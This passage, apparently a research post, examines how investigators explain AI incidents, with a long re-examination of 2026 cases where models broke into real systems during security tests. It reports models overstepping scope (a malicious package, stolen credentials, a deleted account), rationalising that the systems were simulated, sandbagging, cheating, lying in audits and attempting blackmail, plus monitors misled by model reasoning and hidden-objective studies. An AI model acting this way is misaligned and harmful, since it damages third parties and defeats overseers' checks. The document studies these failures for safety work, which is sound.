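If a model performs an act once in 10,000 runs, an investigator needs about 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. With 1,000 runs, the chance is only about 10 percent. An investigator who replays an incident 1,000 times without seeing the act again therefore can't conclude that the transcript is wrong or that someone tampered with the model.

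By the same formula, if an act never occurs in n runs, investigators can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. A hundred runs without the act are therefore compatible with a rate of almost 3 percent, which would mean almost 30,000 incidents a day for a model that handles a million similar tasks a day.

Finding a cause takes many more runs than seeing the act once, because investigators have to compare how often the model acts that way under the original prompt and under an altered one. The last column of the table shows how many runs of each prompt would give an 80 percent chance of detecting that the change had halved the rate, at the usual 5 percent significance threshold.

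| How often the model takes the action | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Runs of each version to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (Kimi's workarounds) | 22 | About 330 |
| 1% | About 300 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 470,000 |

At $10 a run, the comparison in the bottom row would cost more than $9 million. Small samples cost less but give imprecise estimates. For example, Kimi lied in four of 20 audits, which is compatible with a true rate from about 8 to 42 percent.

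Starting runs closer to the act is the most practical way to save money. Kimi K2.5, a more capable model than K2 Thinking, cheated on the secret-number task in only 6 of 99 runs. When Aditya and Gerson had the model continue from the first paragraph of reasoning in one of those six, it cheated in 25 of 29 runs. With a rate that high, a few dozen runs can show whether a change to the prompt makes a large difference. But the result applies only to runs that begin that way, so investigators still need full runs to estimate how common the behaviour is.

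Another method, from the interpretability company Goodfire, requires checkpoints from before and after a round of training. At each token, it exaggerates the difference between the two models' predictions, so behaviour that training made slightly more likely appears much more often. Goodfire expects this to reveal even one-in-a-million behaviour with far fewer runs. The method could help investigators find out what a training update introduced, if the model's developer kept the earlier checkpoint. But the exaggerated model isn't the one that caused the incident, and investigators can infer little from how often it shows a behaviour about how often the real model would have done so.

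### How an experiment can mislead

An intervention may fail to change what it was meant to change. In the maths test, DeepSeek R1 read a document saying that if it scored above 50 percent, the developers wouldn't deploy it and would remove its knowledge of arithmetic. It deliberately underperformed in 60.5 percent of runs, and its reasoning suggested that it took the document as a hint that the user wanted a low score. Aditya and Gerson added a sentence saying they wanted an accurate measure of its maximum ability, but R1 still underperformed in 34.9 percent of runs. Its reasoning showed that it had often read the new sentence and let the document override it. When the researchers removed the confusing cues instead, the rate fell to 4.2 percent. An investigator who had stopped after the first change might have concluded that confusion was only half the explanation.

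A change made to test one cause can also affect another. When the researchers presented the secret-number task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment, cheating fell from 76.8 percent to 56.5 percent. But the casual wording also made Kimi more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The pressure of being assessed may therefore have increased cheating by more than the 20 points measured.

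Strong causes can hide weaker ones. In the funding-email task, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden barely changed how often Kimi K2.5 warned the investors (65 percent against 59). After the researchers had removed several stronger reasons for concern, the same move cut the rate from 19 percent to 3. If they had tested only one factor at a time, they would have wrongly concluded that the country didn't matter. Real incidents can be at least as complicated, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for its own.

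Researchers also disagree about what it proves when a behaviour disappears. The changes that removed R1's confusion also cut deliberate underperformance by OpenAI's o3 from 31.6 percent to zero, and Aditya and Gerson at first concluded that confusion fully explained it. A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 objected. In that study, o3 had underperformed under many wordings, some of which never mentioned deployment. It did so only when the threatened consequence was losing deployment or knowledge, and not when the consequence was unrelated. The researcher added that someone can almost always find an edit that makes bad behaviour go away, and would not be reassured by such edits after a real incident.

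One of the post's researchers replied that the edits had targeted only the confusing cues, without telling the model to do its best, and that the team had developed them on R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged. But the researcher also withdrew the claim that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour. The objection seems right about edits found by trial and error, since enough attempts will probably produce one that works. An edit is much better evidence if investigators choose it in advance because it should matter under one explanation but not under another. They should therefore record their planned changes and predictions before running the experiments.

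Another problem is that models may recognise a test. Aditya and Gerson distinguish between a model that merely notices an artificial setting and one that works out what the test measures and adjusts its behaviour. Kimi K2.5 acted almost identically in the funding-email task whether or not it remarked that the task might be a test, which suggests that it was only noticing the setting. That comparison can't detect suspicions the model never writes down. In the study of the July incident, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised simulations so often that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. Replays of real incidents are also simulations, so models may recognise them too.

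Investigators could measure how often their methods go wrong by testing them on models whose hidden behaviours are already known. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models. Each has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as a hidden political loyalty, and has been trained not to disclose it when asked directly. These models test whether investigators can find a hidden tendency, which is a slightly different task from explaining a known act.

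A closer match would be two models that do the same harmful thing for different reasons. *Model Incrimination* tried a rough version in which a model pays back a friend. In one run, the model has secret instructions to send the money to an address that differs from the friend's by one letter. In the other, the model acts honestly, but its transcript was edited afterwards so that the wrong address appears throughout. Both transcripts show the same payment, and a good investigation should incriminate only the model with the secret instructions.

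### If the reasoning was never written down

Sometimes nobody saved the reasoning the model wrote. If the prompt, files and weights survive, investigators can rerun the model and read the new reasoning it writes. This will show how the model tends to reason in that situation, which is enough to suggest hypotheses, but it can't recover the original reasoning. If a rare line of reasoning led to the incident, it may not appear even in a thousand reruns.

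The loss is greater if the model never put its reasons into words, because new runs will lack them too. Investigators can still change the prompt and count what happens, but they have to think of the right change. The authorship of the note was an obvious thing to test because R1 had remarked on being the same model. Without those remarks, researchers would probably have concentrated on the weapons. Even with a perfect tool for answering yes-or-no questions about a model's motives, someone would still have to think of the question. The dispute over o3 was hard to settle partly because Aditya and Gerson couldn't see that model's full reasoning.

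Investigators who have a model's saved weights can measure how likely it is to write a sentence that it hasn't written. In the secret-number task, Kimi K2 Thinking usually mentioned cheating only near the end of its opening reasoning, which often ran to more than 300 paragraphs. After each paragraph, Aditya and Gerson calculated the probability that the next would begin "But maybe we can cheat". The runs split into two groups within the first ten paragraphs. Kimi went on to cheat in about 80 percent of the runs where the probability rose, but seldom in the others. The researchers could therefore detect the tendency long before Kimi expressed it, but they knew which sentence to try because they had seen Kimi write it in other runs.

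This dependence on written reasoning is likely to become a bigger problem. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. An OpenAI study from November found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. An incident from 2030 may therefore be harder to explain than one from 2026, even if the company involved keeps every log.

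## What can be learned from the inside of an archived model?

If a model doesn't write down its reasons, investigators can look for them in its internal activity. The chips overwrite this activity almost at once, but investigators can reproduce it by running the saved transcript through the saved weights. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called an activation. The weights and the text so far determine these numbers, so the rerun produces the same activations, apart from small rounding differences.

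Feeding the transcript back through the archived model is easier than rerunning the incident. The transcript already contains every word, so the model generates no new text and small differences can't change what happens next. Investigators don't have to simulate the websites the model visited, because the transcript includes their replies too. But the transcript has to be exact. If the system prompt or a passage of reasoning is missing, the activations for everything after the gap will differ from those in the original run.

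Saving the activations would take far more space. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which outputs 10,000 numbers per token, at 2 bytes a number. That is 2 megabytes per token, or 2 terabytes for a transcript of a million tokens, which is as much as the weights of a trillion-parameter model. The weights can regenerate the activations for any number of transcripts.

Researchers can also learn more from old weights as they invent new tools. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden objective to test whether investigators could find it. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues examined the same model with a new technique, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. AI agents using the technique sometimes found the objective without seeing the training data, which earlier methods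 had depended on.

Demand for interpretability tools is growing as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has recently put a lot of effort into investigating why models misbehaved.

### Turning activations into sentences

The new technique, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses two modified copies of the model under investigation:

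1. The researchers record the model's activation at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs describing it.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the original numbers.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor to make its guesses more accurate.

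The researchers score the match by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the score is 0.7. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions leave out a good deal of what the activations contain.

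This score does not reward a description for being true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking at the end of a passage. The verbalizer may have picked up some of Opus 4.5's assumptions. The two copies could also have developed a private code, but paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

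A test of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how an NLA can help distinguish deception from a more innocent cause. Researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem and a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. The NLA descriptions indicated that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and they referred to deception only at the token where it gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how much each internal signal contributes to an output, found that the earlier calculation had outweighed the tool's result.

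### How the descriptions can mislead

NLAs often invent details. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme about a rabbit, one NLA description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. An investigator can catch such an error by reading the transcript, but can't check a statement about what the model was thinking in this way.

In tests on ordinary text, statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about specific details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. These rules are useful, but the researchers tested them only on statements about the text. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, may be impossible to put into words.

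Investigators can check a reading of a model's beliefs by changing something that should affect them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. When they made test prompts more realistic, the NLA descriptions mentioned testing less often or about as often as before. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this suspicion on 26 percent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Investigators could use the same method to find out whether a model suspects that a replay of an incident is staged.

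A low reading is weak reassurance, though. In a blackmail test, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so describing every token of a million-token transcript would take about half a billion tokens. Investigators therefore have to choose which tokens to examine.

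### Scoring single words

The template lens gives a simpler reading. Anthropic, which used it with NLAs to study its 2026 incidents, describes it as measuring how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. To build a template for "probably", researchers average the activations recorded just before the word across many passages. They can then compare this template with the activation at any point in a transcript.

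For example, suppose activations had only two numbers and the template for "probably" was (0.6, 0.8). A common way to compare two such lists is to multiply the numbers in the same positions and add the results. An activation of (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, a close match. Against a template for "certainly" of (0.8, −0.6), it would score only 0.28. An investigator might take the higher score for "probably" as a sign of doubt, even if the model had written that it was sure.

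A single word can have several meanings, so a template for "real" could combine "the real internet" with "real estate". A high score wouldn't show which meaning was involved. Investigators also need to know how high the score is in similar passages where they don't suspect anything.

Anthropic treats agreement between the template lens and an NLA on the same concept as meaningful evidence. This is reasonable, but the two results aren't independent, because both methods read the same activations. For example, if the model has just read the word "real" on a web page, both may pick it up.

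A related tool, the Jacobian lens, looks for signals that make the model more likely to say a particular word later. Tom McGrath of Goodfire called it "a flashlight rather than an overhead lamp". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude’s unspoken thoughts*, the lens may show only pieces of an idea that takes more than one word, such as "prompt injection", and may not show well-practised behaviour at all.

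### Comparing checkpoints

To find out where a tendency came from, investigators can give the same tests or transcripts to checkpoints from before and after a stage of training. If only the later checkpoint has the tendency, that stage probably introduced it. Investigators can also compare the internal activity of the two checkpoints. They may be able to use the same NLA for both, because an NLA trained on one version of a model seems to work on closely related versions.

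After its 2026 incidents, Anthropic used checkpoints to study biased reasoning, in which a model distorts evidence or rules to justify a preferred action. The company ran 12 simulated scenarios five times each and had another model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. During reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, Claude Opus 5's average score fell from about 4.4 early on to about 1.7 near the end. Something in that stage evidently reduced the bias, but the scores don't show what it was.

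Developers can narrow this down with a fork, in which they continue training one checkpoint in two different ways. Any difference between the results must then come from the later training or from chance. Anthropic did this with a checkpoint from midway through the training of Claude Mythos 5. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, and the released version averaged about 4.1. A second version, trained on a wider range of tasks meant to teach appropriate limits, averaged about 2.8. Those tasks included impossible ones that rewarded the model only for accepting failure.

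This is good evidence that the extra tasks helped, as long as nothing else differed, but that condition is easy to break. Before release, Anthropic chose between two candidates for Mythos 5. The one it picked had trained without such tasks, but it had also received penalties for asking unnecessary questions, so comparing the two candidates alone couldn't separate the effects of these two differences.

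Developers can also try to produce the behaviour deliberately. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged cheating, then put it through a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The variant attacked in 38 percent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. So training that encourages cheating can lead to an attack of this kind, but the original attack involved another company's model, and the experiment can't establish what caused it.

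### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Sometimes the cause is in the training data and investigators can find it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in transcripts with four other languages.

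The model seemed to persistently represent the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they searched the data and found such examples. They knew what to search for from the NLA's output, but without the data they would have had only a plausible guess.

The search for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning was less successful, and Anthropic could not identify a definite root cause. It looked through the model's reinforcement learning for episodes in which the model had justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. It found this in about 0.025 percent of episodes, mostly in a group of computer tasks where the intended solution didn't work. The behaviour became less common as training went on, which suggests that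 training wasn't rewarding it.

OpenAI faced a similar problem with its GPT-4o update of April 2025. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes a chatbot that flattered users, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. This became clear only when users reported it. OpenAI had the weights from before and after the update, the training data and the staff who had made the changes, but it could only hypothesize that several changes had combined to cause the flattery. It particularly suspected a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

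Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, blames testing that gave OpenAI little insight into what it was changing inside the model. Better tools might have helped, but combined causes are hard to separate with any tool. If an update consists of four changes, there are 16 possible combinations. The company already has two, the old model and the full update, and would have to train the other 14 to test them all. A few years later, it could do this only if it had also kept the earlier checkpoint and everything needed to resume training.

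| Method | What someone must have kept |
|---|---|
| NLA or template lens | The weights, the software that runs them and the exact transcript |
| Comparing checkpoints | Checkpoints from before and after the training stage, and a record of what changed |
| Training a fork | The earlier checkpoint with its training state, plus the tasks, data and reward rules |
| Tracing to training data | The datasets and the transcripts of reinforcement learning |

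An investigator can build an NLA or a template years later from any large collection of text. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of NLA training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Training an NLA for the largest models would take far more computation.

### Tests with a known answer

The 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues is a rare chance to measure how much a model's weights and data help investigators, because the researchers already knew the cause of the model's behavior. They trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed flaws in these programs, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then taught the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

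Four teams of people looked for the hidden objective. The three that had the weights and the training data all found it, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Four teams are too few to give reliable success rates, and because the three successful teams had both the weights and the data, we can't tell how much each helped.

Later versions of the exercise used AI agents as investigators, so researchers could repeat the search many times with different tools. One tool was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a fixed set of learned features. *White-Box Interpretability* gives examples of these features from Claude Mythos Preview, including "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Bricken and colleagues found that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained without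 the invented documents.

| Investigators | What they could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams | Weights and training data | All found the objective |
| One human team | Conversation only | Did not find it |
| AI agents | Conversation and other interpretability tools, but no NLA or training data | Under 3 percent succeeded |
| AI agents | Conversation and an NLA, but no training data | 12 to 15 percent succeeded |

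With the right tool, access to the weights therefore raised the agents' success rate at least fourfold. The rate was still low, so a single failed search would do little to clear a model. Twenty independent attempts would have a 92 to 96 percent chance of at least one success, but someone would then have to recognise the correct report among the 20.

Training data could be even more useful, but agents did better when they could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, than when they could search all the training data. Agents with all the data tended to assume that the fault lay in the later stages of training and searched there. Those with only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

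The test probably makes the task look easier than it would be after a real incident. The model had read documents that named and explained its flaws, so it already had a concept for an NLA to describe. A model that picked up a bad habit by trial and error may have no such concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which was fair but helped agents with an NLA. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA trained on a later layer of the same model mentioned individual flaws but not the idea that connected them.

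### Does an internal signal explain the act?

Even a correct interpretation of a model's internal signals may not explain what the model did. A model reading a murder mystery will have internal signals for murder, and one visiting a genuine website may have a signal for "real" just because the page contains many realistic details. In testing before the release of Mythos 5, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was aware its reckless actions were transgressive as it took them. Even if this finding is correct, that awareness may have played no part in the model's decision.

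The objection matters more for some questions than for others. Under the strict definition of misalignment, investigators need to know whether the model recognised that it was going against someone's wishes. An internal signal is relevant evidence of this even if it had no effect on the model's behaviour. But to explain why the model acted, or predict what would have stopped it, investigators have to show that changing the signal changes the behaviour.

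The rabbit rhyme shows how such a test works. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA indicated that it was planning to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and changing related words to match. They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations and subtracted the original from the edited one to get a difference, Δ. They then added this to the model's real activation, h:

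new activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, and α sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house". The change worked only about half the time, and some of the results were garbled.

That edit may merely have made the word "mouse" more likely, but another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty instead, and applied the resulting change at a single token of the prompt. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit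 had only swapped reward for penalty, so the signal evidently influenced the choice of number. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

Researchers can also suppress a signal inside a model and see whether its behaviour changes. The Decoder reports that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails in a blackmail test, the Jacobian lens detected the words "fake" and "fictional". The model normally behaved well in this test, but when researchers disabled those signals, it attempted blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising that the test was staged, which nobody could have learned from the original transcripts alone.

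These tests are better at showing that a signal mattered than at ruling it out. When the researchers replaced the activation in the rhyme experiment instead of adding to it, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked on Haiku 3.5, where they knew from earlier research which layer held the plan. A failed intervention may therefore mean only that the investigator chose the wrong layer or token. A strong intervention can also push the model into a state it would never reach by itself, so its behaviour there may reveal little about the incident.

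### Whether there is one motive to find

Lindsey doubts that models have reasons in the human sense. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* also credits Lindsey with the suggestion that a model may be "split-brained", holding a belief at one token but not at another, so two contradictory readings from the same transcript could both be accurate. Lindsey also points out that the underlying language model may influence what the assistant character does in ways the character isn't aware of. If Claude blackmails someone in one scenario, the character isn't necessarily unethical in general.

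The essay's modest definition of a motivation still works well if the same signal appears with the same effect wherever the model misbehaves. If the signal comes and goes within a single run, "the model knew" is too simple a finding. An investigator could instead report that a signal for "real" was present at one step and absent at the next, and give the share of reruns in which suppressing it changed the action. A later investigator with a different theory of how models work could still use that record.

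## How did Anthropic's verdict on its 2026 incidents change on re-examination?

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests, and put most of the blame on the tests. On 9 September it published a second assessment, which found misalignment. The company had the transcripts of all three incidents on both dates, but in September it relied much less on the reasons the models gave in them.

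### The July account

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, supplied the environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the models with access. The prompts also didn't limit where the models could look for the flag. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs the test. It thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulated.

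Some of the evidence against this reading was already in the July report. Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 had written that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided it must be in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that had certified the websites it reached, and partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The certificates and the date were both genuine. Anthropic said the model's persistence fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed, but accepted that the belief was sincere.

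Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, concedes that the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Anthropic attributes this mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. It had identified all three on 24 July and published six days later. The speed was useful, since the two organisations it had reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. But Anthropic could have announced the break-ins without claiming to know the cause. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did this on 4 August with an incident of its own. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes UK AISI researchers as unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

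The second assessment also changed which model looked worst.

| Model | July account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The only one that kept attacking after learning that its target was probably real | Assumed that it had permission, and mostly held back when shown that it didn't |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to a simulation | The most worrying case, with biased reasoning and reckless persistence |
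| Internal research model | Stopped by itself on recognising a real target, a hopeful sign for newer models | May have stopped by luck |
| Early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet found | Less worrying than the other three |

### From 141,000 transcripts to 481 million

Anthropic used AI agents for its first search, which covered 141,006 test runs. The agents missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, including the January run of Opus 4.6. After finding that run in August, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for traces of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. Anthropic reports that this search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

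Finding the known cases again is a sensible check, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four.

The Mythos 5 transcript also shows how an AI reviewer can go wrong. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. This was much the same mistake as the July report's. If the Claude that reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts also read the models' reasoning, similar claims could have misled it.

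Removing the reasoning from a transcript doesn't always help. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. A reviewer who read each transcript with and without its reasoning would have caught both cases.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Mythos 5 had learned from a document in the exercise that someone at the target company regularly installed a Python package that didn't exist yet. It published a malicious package under that name, and fifteen outside systems installed it. All fifteen probably belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One system leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into that firm's live database.

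To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that the system was real, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment for only about 1 percent of its actions. It had treated the results as part of the simulation 72 percent of the time, and 27 percent of the time it had ignored the question of whether the system was real.

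This comparison is a little unfair to Mythos 5. Unlike the fresh copies, it had been told that there was no internet access, which would lead a reasonable investigator to read ambiguous evidence differently. But the effect of that prompt should fade as evidence accumulates. If a model begins 99 percent sure that it is in a simulation, and each result is twice as likely on the real internet, then after ten independent results the odds would favour the real internet by about ten to one. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. Its best defence is that the results weren't independent, because a perfect copy of the internet would produce all of them. However, it never systematically tested whether it was in such a copy.

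Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around action 70, shortly after committing to the malicious package, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88 percent of its answers. The figure fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was close to zero around action 1,400, when the model published the package. The evidence had not weakened, so the decline suggests that the model's own earlier actions were shaping its judgement.

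Two smaller effects fit the same pattern. Acknowledgements rose from 13 to 27 percent when the question included an assurance that the operators would not read the answer. They were also slightly less common just after a dangerous action than after a harmless one (13 versus 17 percent), though this difference could be due to chance.

When the model conceded that real harm was possible, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of cases, the model withdrew the concession and said it was certainly in a simulation. It stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent. Anthropic argues that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of what the model believed. The model may also have had no settled belief and improvised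 both answers.

### What would have stopped it

The replays are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the model's account of itself. Anthropic returned to action 67, where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and changed the preceding results to make the internet look more real, for example by adding genuine certificate details. The share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it went outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 percent. In one run, the model said the package index looked real or was "a very complete simulation", and proceeded anyway.

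When a plainer notice in the tool's output stated that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22 percent of runs, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. So it did matter to the model whether its victims were real, but it acted as though it was permitted to proceed if any doubt remained.

Anthropic then tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read. That fell to 55 percent if the model had taken one step since the reminder, and to 40 percent after three steps. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents. A later investigator therefore can't take a clear instruction in a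 transcript as proof that the instruction still influenced the model when it acted.

### The weaker evidence from inside the model

Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 hadn't written down. The template lens, which scores single words, picked up words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in comparable sentences. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) gave a "this is real" reading for 44 of the 234 actions (19 percent) in which the model explicitly mentioned a simulation, though the model had written nothing like that around those points.

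Anthropic considers these results weakly suggestive but inconclusive on their own. That seems right, since a genuine website can produce a "real" signal by itself. The same measurement from a run that really was simulated would help show how often the NLA produces "real" by mistake.

The evidence of rationalisation is weaker still. For 103 (4 percent) of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, the NLA repeatedly produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that would let it continue, so the phrase may simply describe the text.

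### A lucky stop and an assumed permission

The internal research model investigated much more thoroughly. After its target machine shut down, it spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it had found was real. It labelled 31 percent of the evidence as real, while a fresh copy shown the same evidence piece by piece labelled 66 percent that way. The original model settled on the theory that it was inside a sealed replica, and did so again in 75 percent of replays.

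The model broke into a neighbouring system and stopped only much later, when it saw a real company's name. In July, Anthropic had cited the model's stopping as a reason for cautious optimism. But when Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model continue for up to ten actions, the model backed off in only 5.5 percent of runs. It never backed off when the company name was fictitious, so evidence of a real victim did affect its behaviour, but not reliably.

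A low stopping rate at one moment doesn't mean the model would have continued indefinitely. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43 percent chance of stopping within 100. If the same reasoning led it to continue each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The model was much more willing to quit than to hold back. When Anthropic added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, the model gave up within four turns in every replay that started when it lost its target. The early Opus 4.6 checkpoint had tried to quit eight times in the original run, after it accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it another machine's network address. A fault in Anthropic's test software blocked the command. The checkpoint then broke into a third party's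 machine, collected credentials and read someone's personal information. When asked, it always said it had authority to do this. In these two cases, a working way to quit might have prevented the attack, which supports part of the July verdict.

Opus 4.7 did the most visible damage. It downloaded users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account. When Anthropic interrupted the run to ask, 89 percent of the model's answers were that the company was real and 75 percent were that the model was authorised. The usual guess was that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. The banner and the operator's note forbidding access changed the model's behaviour a lot, but a record showing that the company was years old made almost no difference. Unprompted doubts about its permission appeared in only 1.5 percent of replays.

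When asked who had granted the permission, Opus 4.7 always admitted that nobody had. The research model always admitted that the accusation of biased reasoning was at least partly true. These admissions carry little weight as confessions because the questions strongly suggested the answers, but they do show that both models could recognize the flaw once someone pointed to it.

### Misalignment in which sense?

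The September verdict on Mythos 5 is well supported under the wide definition, which includes recklessness and biased reasoning. The best evidence is that the model's statements changed with the signs of realism but its conduct didn't. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons of this kind, because a grading program that is too strict or too lenient should affect both sides of the comparison about equally.

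On the narrow definition, the verdict depends on what the model knew. The answers around action 70 suggest it knew of a risk. But Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The model never hid what it had done, and it abandoned the original route once the facts were beyond doubt. On this evidence, Mythos 5 recognised a risk, persuaded itself to dismiss it and went ahead, which falls short of knowing defiance.

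The incidents involving the research model and the Opus 4.6 checkpoint look more like mistakes, made more likely by careless reasoning and an impossible task. The prompts in all four incidents were also ambiguous, because none listed the systems in scope. Anthropic said in July that a clear list would probably have kept Claude off the internet, and the effect of the scope reminder on Mythos 5 supports this.

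The July report was right that the open connection was the immediate cause of the incidents, and Anthropic still holds that view. But the report was wrong to treat this operational failure as a reason to doubt that there was also an alignment failure, because the open connection had exposed one.

### Newer models and the search for a cause

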